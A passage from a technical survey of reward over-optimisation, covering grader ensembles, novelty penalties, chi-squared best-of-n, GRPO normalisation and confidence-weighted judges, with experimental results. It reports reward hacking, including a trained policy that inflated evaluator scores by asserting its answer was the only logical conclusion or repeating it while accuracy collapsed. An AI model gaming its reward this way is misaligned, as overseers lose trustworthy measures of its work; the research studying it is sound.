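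*Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates how heavy the tail of the scores is for each prompt and selects more cautiously when it is heavy. The identification limit applies here too, because a few extremely high scores may belong to excellent responses or to overrated ones. Gui and colleagues did not test this method, but they tested whether the spread of the top scores predicts where limiting n would help. Given one case where a limit helped and one where it didn't, the spread ranked them correctly only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Two measures that require labels did much better, at 98% for a measure of true quality among the top-scoring responses and 97% for ordinary ranking accuracy.

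### An audit with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested an ensemble of four reward models, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. The ensemble picked the best of 32 responses from each of two small language models, and a separate reward model built on Llama stood in for the true reward. The four reward models in the ensemble were equivalent to 1.56 independent ones on one language model's responses and 1.49 on the other's.

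Compared with one of the DeBERTa graders alone, the ensemble reduced the overestimate of the chosen response from 1.19 to 0.80 in one case and from 1.27 to 0.69 in the other. The quality gap between the chosen response and the best of the 32 fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. Both the number of graders and the graders themselves differ in these comparisons.

Afrin and Shihab tried all 31 combinations of five graders on school mathematics problems with exact answers. Together, the five graders chose a correct answer 10.0% of the time, which was 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8) more than single graders did on average. They also overrated their choices less. No way of weighting the graders chose clearly better answers than the plain average. The test had limited power because the small model being graded produced a correct answer among its 32 attempts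 on only 41% of the problems.

### What an imperfect anchor can establish

The figure of 1.5 effective graders depends on the anchor, the Llama reward model, which also makes errors. If its score is q + η instead of q, every grader's measured error contains −η, so noise in the anchor looks exactly like a shared error. For example, if four graders and the anchor all have independent errors with variance 1, the graders' measured errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the effective number comes out as 1.6 instead of 4. A result close to the audit's could therefore come from graders with no shared error.

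An anchor can also make graders look independent when they share an error. If the anchor makes the same mistake, as it may when trained on the same preference data, subtracting its score removes the shared error. Kim and colleagues observed the same effect when they used one language model's answers to grade other models. The grading model overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

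Afrin and Shihab measure each grader's errors against two anchors and use the covariance between the two sets of measurements. If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the graders' errors, they cancel out, leaving only the graders' own errors. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, a single noisy anchor gave estimates as high as 1.63, while two anchors gave about 0.62.

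Independent anchors are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families and found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one model must have measured quality poorly on the open-ended prompts, but we cannot tell which from the scores alone.

A noisy reference, such as human ratings, can still confirm a particular suspected error if its noise averages out. Suppose graders overrate answers written as lists by half a point, and human ratings are unbiased but vary with a standard deviation of 1. Comparing the graders' scores with human ratings of 100 such answers, one rating per answer, gives an estimate of the average error with a standard error of about 0.1. If the human raters also overrate lists, collecting more ratings does not remove their bias from the estimate.

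An exact answer check has no such noise, but it measures only whether the final answer is right, and a useful guarantee can still require many samples. Afrin and Shihab derived a certificate that limits how much quality a search can lose, and applied it to the mathematics problems with the exact check as one anchor and a reward model as the other. With 80 pairs of responses, the estimated variance of the ensemble's error was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61. In all 855 settings, the certificate guaranteed only that quality, measured from 0 to 1, would fall by no more than 1. They estimate that a useful result would take about 100,000 pairs.

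Even exact labels on a small pool can miss rare errors that a larger search would find. Suppose two graders differ only on the top-scoring 1 in 10,000 responses. By a bound from Gui and colleagues, the quality of their best-of-32 choices differs by at most 0.3% of the possible range, but the limit rises to 63% for best-of-10,000.

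## Experiments with checkable answers: penalising unfamiliar responses

Researchers have used school mathematics problems to test penalties based on how unfamiliar a response is. A program can check the final answers, so these experiments need no gold model or judge that might share the grader's mistakes. The penalties do not depend on disagreement between graders, so they might catch some of the errors that a whole ensemble shares.

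### Turning curiosity into caution

Some reinforcement learning methods give an agent a bonus for curiosity. A small network predicts features of what the agent observes, and the bonus is larger where the prediction is worse, because a bad prediction usually means the agent has not been in that situation before. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) turn this bonus into a penalty, which they call caution, for unfamiliar responses.

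They start with a finished reward model and read off the list of numbers that its tenth layer produces for a prompt and response. Call this list T. The language model then writes ordinary responses to training problems, and a second, smaller network learns to predict T for them. This step needs prompts but no labels. If P is the second network's prediction, the uncertainty of a new response is its squared error:

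u = ‖P − T‖²

Best-of-n standardises the rewards r and uncertainties u to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then keeps the response with the highest r − λu. The second network was trained only on ordinary responses, so it should predict T well for similar text and badly for other kinds.

An ensemble penalty depends on differences between scores, while u depends on how the reward model represents the text, so u can be large even if every grader would overrate the response by the same amount. In the earlier example, five graders all scored the bad response C at about 3.0. Caution could lower that score if C were written unusually. If C were an ordinary-looking wrong answer, it would probably get a small penalty, because the second network was trained on the language model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Dai and colleagues' behaviour-supported regularisation also measures familiarity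 directly, but token by token.

Caution takes less compute than an ensemble because it needs only one reward model, and computing u takes about as much work as computing the reward. But u measures whether a response is typical of the language model, which is only a proxy for whether the reward model's training data covered it.

### Accuracy with 512 responses

Yu, Wu and Block used the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to write up to 512 responses per problem, and OASST, a small public reward model, to score them. They trained the second network on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. They tested it on other GSM8K problems, the harder mathematics problems in MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks that are mostly not mathematical. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

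| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the over-optimisation. The paper describes accuracy as rising steadily with n, the number of responses drawn, but its figures include a fall of 1.5 points from the peak. The reported improvement of 15.5% compares the best accuracy with the penalty to the reward model's accuracy at 512 responses. With 512 responses for both, the gain is 9.6 percentage points. A developer who knew the best n for the reward model alone could have gained 7.8 of those points without the penalty, by drawing fewer responses. The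 penalty is useful mainly because developers usually don't know the best n.

### Why dropping the grader helped

On BigBench-Hard, selecting by familiarity alone gave twice the accuracy of the combined method. It also did best on MATH-500, and on GSM8K, adding the reward model gained only 0.8 points at n = 512. It is not obvious why choosing the most typical response would find correct answers.

Adding the reward model's scores to the penalty gave worse results than the penalty alone, partly because the reward model did so badly. At n = 1 every method picks the same single response, so the accuracy of a randomly picked response on BigBench-Hard can be no higher than the reward model's peak of 17.3%. The penalty alone beat that peak by almost 5 points, while the reward model's top choices out of 512 were almost never right.

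An accuracy of 1.7% is also suspiciously low. Many BigBench-Hard questions are multiple-choice or yes-or-no, so guessing would do much better. Most of the responses the reward model chose therefore probably contained no answer that the checker could read.

The examples in the paper are consistent with this. The instructions for GSM8K asked for the final number after a row of hash signs. In one problem about laundry, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, step-by-step solution with a mistake halfway through, and it did not use the required format. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. In another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th place to first. Yu, Wu and Block note that on easier problems most responses contain the correct answer but some break the format, and that the penalty filters those out.

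Following the format is part of the task, so this is a real improvement. However, a one-line program could also discard responses without the hash signs, and the paper does not compare caution with such a filter, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from recognising bad reasoning.

### Which parts of the method matter

To find the best strength for the penalty, Yu, Wu and Block varied its share of the total weight, with the reward getting the rest. They also tried the usual curiosity method, in which the second network predicts the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features. These are the GSM8K accuracies at n = 512:

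| Weight on the penalty | Reward model's features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 79.8% | 72.9% |

Random features helped much less, so the benefit depends on the kind of unfamiliarity being measured. A network trained to judge responses presumably represents differences in format and style that a random network obscures. Reading the features from a deeper layer also helped, raising accuracy at the largest n from 77% with the second layer to 84% with the tenth on a subset of 100 problems.

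A more accurate second network made the penalty worse. Networks with the reward model's full architecture had about half the prediction error of simpler ones, but final accuracy was 78–80% with them and 81–82% with the simpler networks. Yu, Wu and Block suggest that the stronger networks also learned to predict the features of unfamiliar responses. The method depends on the second network failing to generalise to those responses, and a developer can't judge that from its error on ordinary ones.

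### What the linear theorem assumes

The paper also proves that caution beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting. Each response is a vector with a familiar part a and an unfamiliar part b, which are independent and normally distributed. The true reward is θ · a, and the reward model's score is θ · a + w · b, so all of its error comes from the unfamiliar part.

In the simplest version, the second network is a matrix W that starts at random values W₀ and learns to imitate a fixed random matrix W*. The training responses have no unfamiliar part, so training makes W match W* on familiar directions and leaves it at W₀ on all others. The prediction error is then

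‖(W₀ − W*)b‖

If the matrices have enough rows, this is nearly proportional to the length of b. The penalty therefore grows with the unfamiliar part of a response and is unaffected by the familiar part.

Let s be the standard deviation of the true reward and e that of the error, and let mₙ again be the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The best of the n responses has an expected true reward of s · mₙ, while the one that the reward model picks has

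s · mₙ / √(1 + e²/s²)

If e equals s, best-of-n gets only 71% of the available quality, however large n is. With a large enough λ, the penalised choice falls short of the best response by at most a fixed amount. Since mₙ keeps growing, this shortfall becomes a negligible share of the total.

The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that the true reward depends only on a. Under this assumption, an unfamiliar feature can mislead the reward model but can never make a response better, which rules out good answers of a new kind. The training responses in the experiments also came from the same language model as the responses being scored, so they would have contained the unfamiliar part. In the theorem's setting, ordinary best-of-n keeps improving as n grows, though more slowly than it should. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why accuracy fell on GSM8K.

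### Limiting how often a response can win

Block had earlier worked on a method that leaves the scores unchanged and limits how far selection can change the language model's output. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from the grader's average squared error ε² over the starting model's responses. Best-of-n can choose a response at most n times as often as the starting model produces it, so the average squared error of the chosen responses is at most nε², and their average error is at most √n · ε. A larger n makes the pool more likely to contain a good response, but it also raises these limits on error.

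Their method gives each response y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, (r(y) − t)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model, β sets the amount of caution, and t is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the exact solution when the developer charges the policy for χ² divergence, a measure of distance that punishes large increases in a response's probability more heavily than KL divergence does. To sample from it, the algorithm draws n responses and uses their scores to estimate t. It then goes through a set of draws and accepts each with a probability proportional to (r − t)/β, or zero if that is negative. The first response accepted is the output.

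Under the χ² penalty, a response's probability grows linearly with its score instead of exponentially. In an earlier example, the starting model used a harmful style once in a million responses, and the grader scored that style 10 points above everything else. With a coefficient of 0.5, the best policy under a KL penalty used the style more than 99% of the time. With β = 0.5, the best policy under the χ² penalty uses it only about 21 times as often as the starting model, or in roughly one response in 48,000.

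The guarantee depends on coverage, measured by C, the ratio of a good policy's probability for a response to the starting model's, averaged over the good policy's responses. With the best β, the method falls short of the good policy by at most a constant times √(Cε²). In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For best-of-n with the best n, the corresponding limit is about (Cε²)^(1/3). If C is 16 and ε is 0.01, the limits are 0.04 and 0.12, ignoring constants and logarithms. Drawing more responses never weakens the χ² guarantee, but the best β depends on C and ε, which a developer seldom knows. Like the earlier guarantees for pessimism, this one assumes a bound on the grader's error, but only on the average error.

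Huang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems with up to 8,192 responses per problem. The table shows how much selection changed Mistral-7B's accuracy relative to a single response. The researchers report the best β for each case.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, χ² method | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, χ² method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
| Gemma-based | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
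| Llama-based | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| ArmoRM | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n was worse than not selecting, while the χ² method produced a small gain. With ArmoRM, the largest of the four, the χ² method improved results by about 10 points less than best-of-n on each task, although the difference on MATH is within the margins of error. Many of the differences across all the experiments were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suggest that right-or-wrong answers favour best-of-n, because their theory predicts that it does nearly as well as any method on such tasks if n is well chosen. They expect the χ² method to have a larger advantage on tasks such as grading whole proofs.

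Yu, Wu and Block object that the χ² method is too conservative because it holds back every rare response, whether or not its score is likely to be wrong. The limit that contains the harmful style therefore also suppresses rare correct answers. Suppose the starting model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and an accurate grader gives that solution 1 and everything else 0. With β = 0.1, the χ² method outputs the solution about 1.1% of the time, however many responses it draws, while best-of-1,000 outputs it 63% of the time.

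Caution would not penalise this solution if it looked like ordinary text, but it would penalise a correct solution that looked unusual, so the two methods reject different good answers. Yu, Wu and Block compared them on GSM8K and found that caution was more stable than the χ² method as n grew, and that combining the two was about as stable as caution alone.

### Choosing how hard to select

A developer with some checked answers can look for the point at which stronger selection starts to do harm, without measuring unfamiliarity. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that for best-of-n and some similar methods, the true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best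 setting.

One of their methods is soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(kr), where r is the grader's score. At k = 0 the grader has no influence, and as k grows the choice approaches ordinary best-of-n. The best k is the one at which score and true reward are uncorrelated among the responses the method would choose. If they are positively correlated, a larger k would help, and if they are negatively correlated, k is too large. Another method, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. Without any training, it produces almost the same output distribution as the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

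Khalaf and colleagues tested these ideas with simulated true rewards. In one test, they made the grader misleading only for the top 5% of its scores. With about 50 or more responses, a well-chosen k gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. In another test, they reused Coste and colleagues' responses and trained their own small reward models following the same design. When those models led to over-optimisation, the right setting kept the gold score near its peak.

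This approach needs true rewards for a sample of responses, which answer checks can supply. But it applies a single setting to all prompts, and Huang and colleagues point out that the n at which over-optimisation begins may be impossible to know for each prompt. A setting tuned on GSM8K could easily be too strong for BigBench-Hard, where the same reward model did far more damage.

### Four evaluators in a training run

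All these experiments select among responses from a fixed language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* used GSM8K to track a policy, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, during training. An evaluator that was not given the correct answer was asked "Is the answer correct?", and the policy's reward increased with the probability the evaluator assigned to "Yes". When the policy served as its own evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from the answer key.

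With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to declare that its answer was the only logical conclusion, or to repeat the final answer many times. The ensemble described earlier, which averages in the verdicts of Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models, did not prevent the collapse. The policy again found formulaic arguments that most of the evaluators accepted.

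The ensemble's reward was already somewhat pessimistic because it averaged the logarithms of the probabilities. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average probability is 74.5%, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of only 31%. A single low probability could therefore lower the reward sharply. The policy still found wrong answers that scored well, which is the kind of shared error that no rule for combining scores can detect.

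Anchoring the evaluator with some true answers worked much better. When the researchers included the true answer in its prompt for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long run. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly. GSM8K has short numerical answers, so a few known answers may help more there than on open-ended tasks.

### Good answers that look unfamiliar

A novelty penalty can also rule out correct answers. Suppose the usual approach to a problem fails, and 5% of the responses solve it by an unusual one. The second network was trained mostly on the usual approach, so the correct solutions get the larger penalty. At the best setting in the table above, the penalty has four times the weight of the reward. A solution whose uncertainty is one standard deviation higher then needs a reward four standard deviations higher to make up for it.

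The experiments with caution hardly test this drawback. In GSM8K, the correct solutions are mostly short, conventional calculations, so typical responses are often right. Yu, Wu and Block report overall accuracy but not how often the penalty rejected a correct response in favour of a wrong one. The gains on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard show that the penalty can help on new kinds of problem. But overall accuracy can rise even if accuracy falls on the problems that need an unusual solution, and that fall matters most when people want a model to find something new.

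It is also unknown whether caution would still work if a policy were trained on the penalised reward. Choosing among 512 responses moves the output distribution at most 5.2 nats of KL divergence from the original policy, by the best-of-n formula, and reinforcement learning can move it much further. A policy trained on r − λu would be rewarded for finding text that scores too highly and that the second network predicts well. The weaker results with more accurate networks suggest that such text exists, because an accurate network can also predict well on responses unlike its training data.

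A developer would also have to decide whether to update the second network during training. If it stays fixed, the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model's usual responses, even when the change improves the answers. If it keeps training on the policy's new responses, any trick the policy uses often enough becomes familiar, and the penalty on it fades. The empty phrases in the meta-evaluation experiment would probably have been unfamiliar to a network trained on the starting model's responses, so a penalty from a fixed network might have delayed the collapse. This is a guess, because none of these experiments trained a policy against such a penalty.

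## How much weight to give each grader on unfamiliar inputs

A developer can give more reliable graders more weight in the combined score. Reweighting can't help where all the graders are unreliable, so the developer also has to decide how far that score should move the policy.

### Weights when the errors are known

Take two graders that score on the same scale and make independent errors averaging zero. If their errors have variances v₁ and v₂, the most accurate weighted average gives each grader a weight proportional to 1/v:

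w₁ = (1/v₁) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

If two graders' errors have standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, their variances are 0.25 and 4, and weighting each grader by the inverse of its variance gives weights of about 0.94 and 0.06. The weighted average has an error of 0.49, which is hardly better than the good grader alone. A plain average has an error of 1.03, about twice as large.

For correlated errors, let Σ be the covariance matrix, with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere, and let **1** be a column of ones. The best weights are then

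w = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**)

If the two graders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the weights become 1.08 and −0.08. The poor grader's error then includes a magnified version of the good grader's error, so subtracting a little of the poor grader's score cancels some of the good grader's error. But the error falls only from 0.50 to 0.48, and a negative weight rewards the policy for responses that one grader scores badly. Afrin and Shihab note that ruling out negative weights requires solving a constrained version of the problem. Here, that would give weights of 1 and 0.

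If the weights sum to 1, an error that all graders share equally appears in full in the combined score, whatever the weights are. The best weights therefore depend only on the graders' individual errors.

### Why familiar data give the wrong weights

Developers usually estimate the variances from labelled responses to mostly familiar inputs. If the first grader's error grows from 0.5 to 3 on a new subject while the second's stays at 2, the old weights of 0.94 and 0.06 give a combined error of 2.83. A plain average would give 1.80, and the best weights for the new subject, 0.31 and 0.69, would give 1.66. The old weights do worse than a plain average because they rely almost entirely on the first grader, which is now the less accurate one.

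In practice, which of two graders is more accurate can depend on the subject. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* compared a decision model, which is a language model adapted to give probabilities for a fixed set of options, with a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. The decision model was better at separating correct from incorrect answers in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following, while the reward model was better in code and graduate-level science. Weights fitted on mathematics would therefore favour the decision model in code, where it is the weaker grader.

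### A penalty on the whole prompt cancels

A developer may distrust every score for a prompt x, perhaps because the subject is new to all the graders. Subtracting the same penalty a(x) from the score of every response to x does not solve this problem.

If the penalty u(x, y) has the same value a(x) for every response y to a prompt x, it doesn't change which response best-of-n picks, because all n scores fall by the same amount. It doesn't change the best policy under a KL penalty either. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that this policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^((r(x, y) − u(x, y))/τ) and then rescales. When u(x, y) = a(x), every response's probability includes the same factor e^(−a(x)/τ), which the rescaling removes.

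The penalty also cancels in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), now a standard way to train language models. As described earlier, it compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. The result is called the response's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A separate term penalises KL divergence. Three responses with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 get advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty of 5 from every reward also lowers the group mean by 5, so the advantages stay the same. PPO replaces the group mean with a learned prediction of the reward for each prompt. Once that prediction accounts for the penalty, the penalty cancels out in PPO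 too.

Subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the reward affects training only if the penalty differs between responses to the same prompt. A developer who distrusts the grader's scores for every response to a prompt can scale down the update, drop the prompt or strengthen the KL penalty.

### What scaling does, and by how much to scale

Multiply the reward for prompt x by a weight w(x) between 0 and 1. The best policy under a KL penalty is then proportional to

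π₀(y | x) · e^(w(x) · r(x, y)/τ)

Scaling down the reward by w(x) gives the same policy as raising the KL coefficient from τ to τ/w(x). As w(x) approaches 0, the policy returns to the starting model. In an earlier example with τ = 0.1, a response that the grader scored 0.5 too high got 148 times the relative weight it should have. With w(x) = 0.2, it gets only 2.7 times that weight.

A simple model suggests how large w(x) should be. Let true reward have variance s² among the responses to a prompt, and let the grader's error have variance v, with both normally distributed and independent. A gap of one point between two scores then corresponds to an expected gap in true reward of

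s² / (s² + v)

Each grader's weight is the reliability in Arbuzov's formula from the first section. If s is 1, the weight is 0.8 for an error of 0.5 and 0.2 for an error of 2. The variance v has to include any error that the graders share, so it can't be estimated from their disagreement alone.

Scaling the scores has no effect in best-of-n, because multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest. The developer instead has to draw fewer responses for the doubtful prompt, or use soft best-of-n with a smaller k.

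### How GRPO can undo the scaling

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can cancel the weight. Multiplying the rewards 3, 2 and 1 by 0.1 gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but it also cuts their standard deviation to a tenth, so the advantages are still 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The KL term doesn't change either, so the distrusted prompt moves the policy as much as it would without the weight.

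*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) measured a related effect in language-model agents trained with a small extra reward for each step. When every attempt at a task failed, only these small rewards still varied, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards scaled them up to advantages of 5 to 9 standard deviations. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that this division makes updates noisier on prompts where rewards vary little. Other things equal, reducing the standard deviation to a tenth raises the minimum squared error of the update a hundredfold.

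The division also weights prompts in its own way, regardless of how reliable the grader is. For right-or-wrong rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the weight that GRPO gives to a small improvement on a prompt the policy solves with probability p:

1 / √(p(1 − p))

GRPO divides each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt's responses. This gives a prompt a weight of 2 if the policy solves it half the time and 4.6 if the policy solves it 5% or 95% of the time. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so every prompt gets a weight of 1.

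Leaving out the division lets w(x) take effect, and it can also help when rewards are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving it out improved both the quality and the variety of responses with a Bradley-Terry reward model, but made little difference with exact rewards.

Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards can also do harm. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Averaged over five runs, the model used the correct format 76% of the time with ordinary GRPO and 0% of the time without the division.

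It may be safer to keep dividing by each prompt's standard deviation and multiply the resulting advantages by w(x). Dividing by a single batch-wide standard deviation would also preserve the prompts' relative weights. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) points out that only the per-prompt version adapts the scaling factor to each prompt, and this adaptation cancels a weight applied before the division.

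### Scaling single responses

Scaling can also apply to one response at a time, by shrinking an uncertain response's advantage towards zero. This mostly leaves the response's probability unchanged, whereas pessimism subtracts a penalty and so makes the response less likely.

Pan and colleagues, whose quantile-based reward model was described earlier, show how one unreliable score can distort the advantages in GRPO. In their example, the policy generates four responses to a request for a brief tip. The reward model gives 8 to a good response and 20 to a long, repetitive one that it scores unreliably. The group mean is 9, so the good response gets an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one gets +1.66, and training would discourage the good response. Their method splits the variance of the rewards into signal and noise, using the width of each response's prediction interval as its noise, and gives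 noisier responses less weight.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead ask how easily a small change in the reward model's final layer could reverse the sign of an advantage. Let h be the response's embedding and h̄ the group's average embedding. The smallest such change has size

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

The method multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the amount of caution. This shifts every advantage towards zero, and possibly past it, by ε‖h − h̄‖. If that amount is 0.4, advantages of 1 and −1 become 0.6 and −0.6. An advantage of 0.2 passes zero and becomes −0.2, because the method lets the sign flip when the evidence for the original sign is weak.

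In most settings, this method won more often than Dr. GRPO, Coste and colleagues' ensemble penalty, AdvPO or behaviour-supported regularisation, as judged by a gold reward model. It needs only one reward model and doesn't need that model's training data. But it measures sensitivity only to the final layer, so an error in the embedding can produce an advantage that is large and stable but wrong.

### Confidence-weighted judges

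Three studies from late 2026 tested ways of using uncertainty while training a policy. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used pairs of language-model judges to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical and scientific questions. Each judge rated a response from 1 to 5 against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. The probabilities that the judge assigned to the five ratings gave an expected rating and a variance, and the judge's weight was

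1 / (1 + variance)

A judge that is certain of a 4 has a weight of 1. A judge split evenly between 1 and 5 has an expected rating of 3, a variance of 4 and a weight of 0.2. Their weighted average is 3.83, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

The method also drops responses on which the judges disagree too much. It replaces the reward of such a response with the mean of the others in the group, so that its advantage is zero. In the medical experiments the limit was 1.2 rating points. These are the scores on HealthBench, a test of health conversations:

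| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 |
| Gemini alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean | 0.307 |
| The same, dropping disagreements | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, confidence-weighted | 0.330 |
| The same, dropping disagreements | 0.364 |

Neither averaging nor confidence weighting beat the best single judge until the researchers also dropped cases where the judges disagreed too much. Confidence weighting mattered when combined with this filter, since plain averaging with the last pair of judges and the same limit on disagreement scored only 0.295. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with exact answers, the full method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, which is not a significant difference over five training runs.

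The size of the gain on HealthBench is uncertain. In a trial on 1,000 of its prompts, a limit that dropped 5% of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but one that dropped 2% lowered it to 0.273. Removing so few responses should not lower the score that much, so much of the difference may come from variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues also chose the limit using prompts that were in the final test. GPT-4o mini was both a training judge and the evaluator, although the method still ranked first when a judge from another model family regraded the responses.

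The filter may not reduce a prompt's influence even when the judges disagree about most of the responses to it. If the method drops four of eight responses, it replaces their rewards with the mean, which shrinks the group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so the other four advantages become about 1.4 times larger than if it had normalised those four alone. The group as a whole then affects the policy as strongly as one with no disagreements.

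Dropping responses on which the judges disagree also leaves shared biases in place. Training with DeepSeek alone lengthened the average response from 1,610 to 4,260 characters, and training with GPT-4o mini alone lengthened it to 3,869. If both judges favour long answers, length won't make them disagree. Liu and colleagues also warn that the filter can discard a response when one judge has correctly flagged a safety problem that the other missed.

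### Weights for single criteria

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, weight the criteria within a rubric instead of the judges. A language model decides whether a response meets each criterion by answering six paraphrases of the same question. The majority answer is the verdict, and the share of answers that differ from it measures the uncertainty.

About 2,000 criteria with known answers turn this measure into a weight. For each of them, the method records the gap between the correct answer (0 or 1) and the share of "yes" verdicts. The weight of a new verdict is a conformal p-value:

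(1 + number of recorded gaps at least as large as the new one) / (1 + number of recorded gaps)

The gap for the new verdict is the share of answers that disagree with the majority. A unanimous verdict has a gap of 0 and always gets a weight of 1. A four-to-two verdict has a gap of 1/3, and if 12% of the recorded gaps are at least that large, its weight is about 0.12. The method then rescales the weights within each response to sum to 1.

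With three recent language models as verifiers, the weights improved agreement with the preferred response on all five benchmarks, by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points over equal weights. The gains from training with GRPO for 150 steps were large:

| Policy and test | Equal weights | Conformal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Arena-Hard win rate | 61.9% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, GPQA Diamond accuracy | 55.1% | 65.7% |
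| GLM-4 9B, Arena-Hard win rate | 30.0% | 48.7% |
| GLM-4 9B, GPQA Diamond accuracy | 33.3% | 50.0% |

The paper reports these figures without margins of error. Part of the gain may come from asking each question six times, since a simpler weighting based on the same repeated verdicts raised the first figure to 67.3%.

The method guarantees that the chance of a verdict being correct and still getting a weight of α or less is at most α. Nothing limits the weight of a wrong verdict, so if all six paraphrases lead the verifier to the same mistake, that mistake gets the full weight of 1. The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that training can undermine this resemblance.

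Rescaling the weights within each response removes the effect of overall uncertainty, much as GRPO does. If the verifier's uncertainty is equally high for every criterion, the rescaled weights are the same as if it were equally low.

### Calibrated probabilities as rewards

A judge that reports calibrated probabilities can have less influence on training when it is less certain. If it gives one answer a 90% chance of being correct and another 10%, their distances from the mean are 0.4 and −0.4. If it gives them 55% and 45%, the distances are 0.05 and −0.05, so the update is an eighth as large. GRPO normally divides these distances by their standard deviation, which would turn both pairs into 1 and −1, so *Calibrated Decision Rewards* leaves out that step.

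The paper's judge estimates whether a mathematical solution is correct, using both orders of the answer options to cancel any preference for the one listed first. A two-parameter formula, fitted to 1,024 labelled answers, then corrects the average probability. The judge stayed slightly underconfident throughout a short training run. Its expected calibration error on the policy's own answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge built on the same language model that took its probabilities from next-word predictions.

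Training with the better calibrated judge raised the policy's accuracy on MATH500 from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as training with the answer key (76.9%). Random rewards gave 72.8%. The less well calibrated judge gave 75.5%, which is not significantly lower than 76.8%, so this experiment doesn't show that better calibration produces a better policy. One reason may be that in 57% of the groups the eight answers were all right or all wrong, which left little for either judge to distinguish.

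The judge was less well calibrated on hard problems. On questions that the policy mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. A policy trained on those questions with the judge's scores, including credit for partial progress, reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for one trained with the answer key. That gap could be due to chance, because each policy in the study was trained only once.

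The judge was overconfident on code too. It gave some programs more than a 90% chance of being correct, but only 74% of those were. Refitting the two parameters with 100 labelled programs cut the calibration error by over a third, from 0.142 to 0.090.

### An audit that favoured no rule

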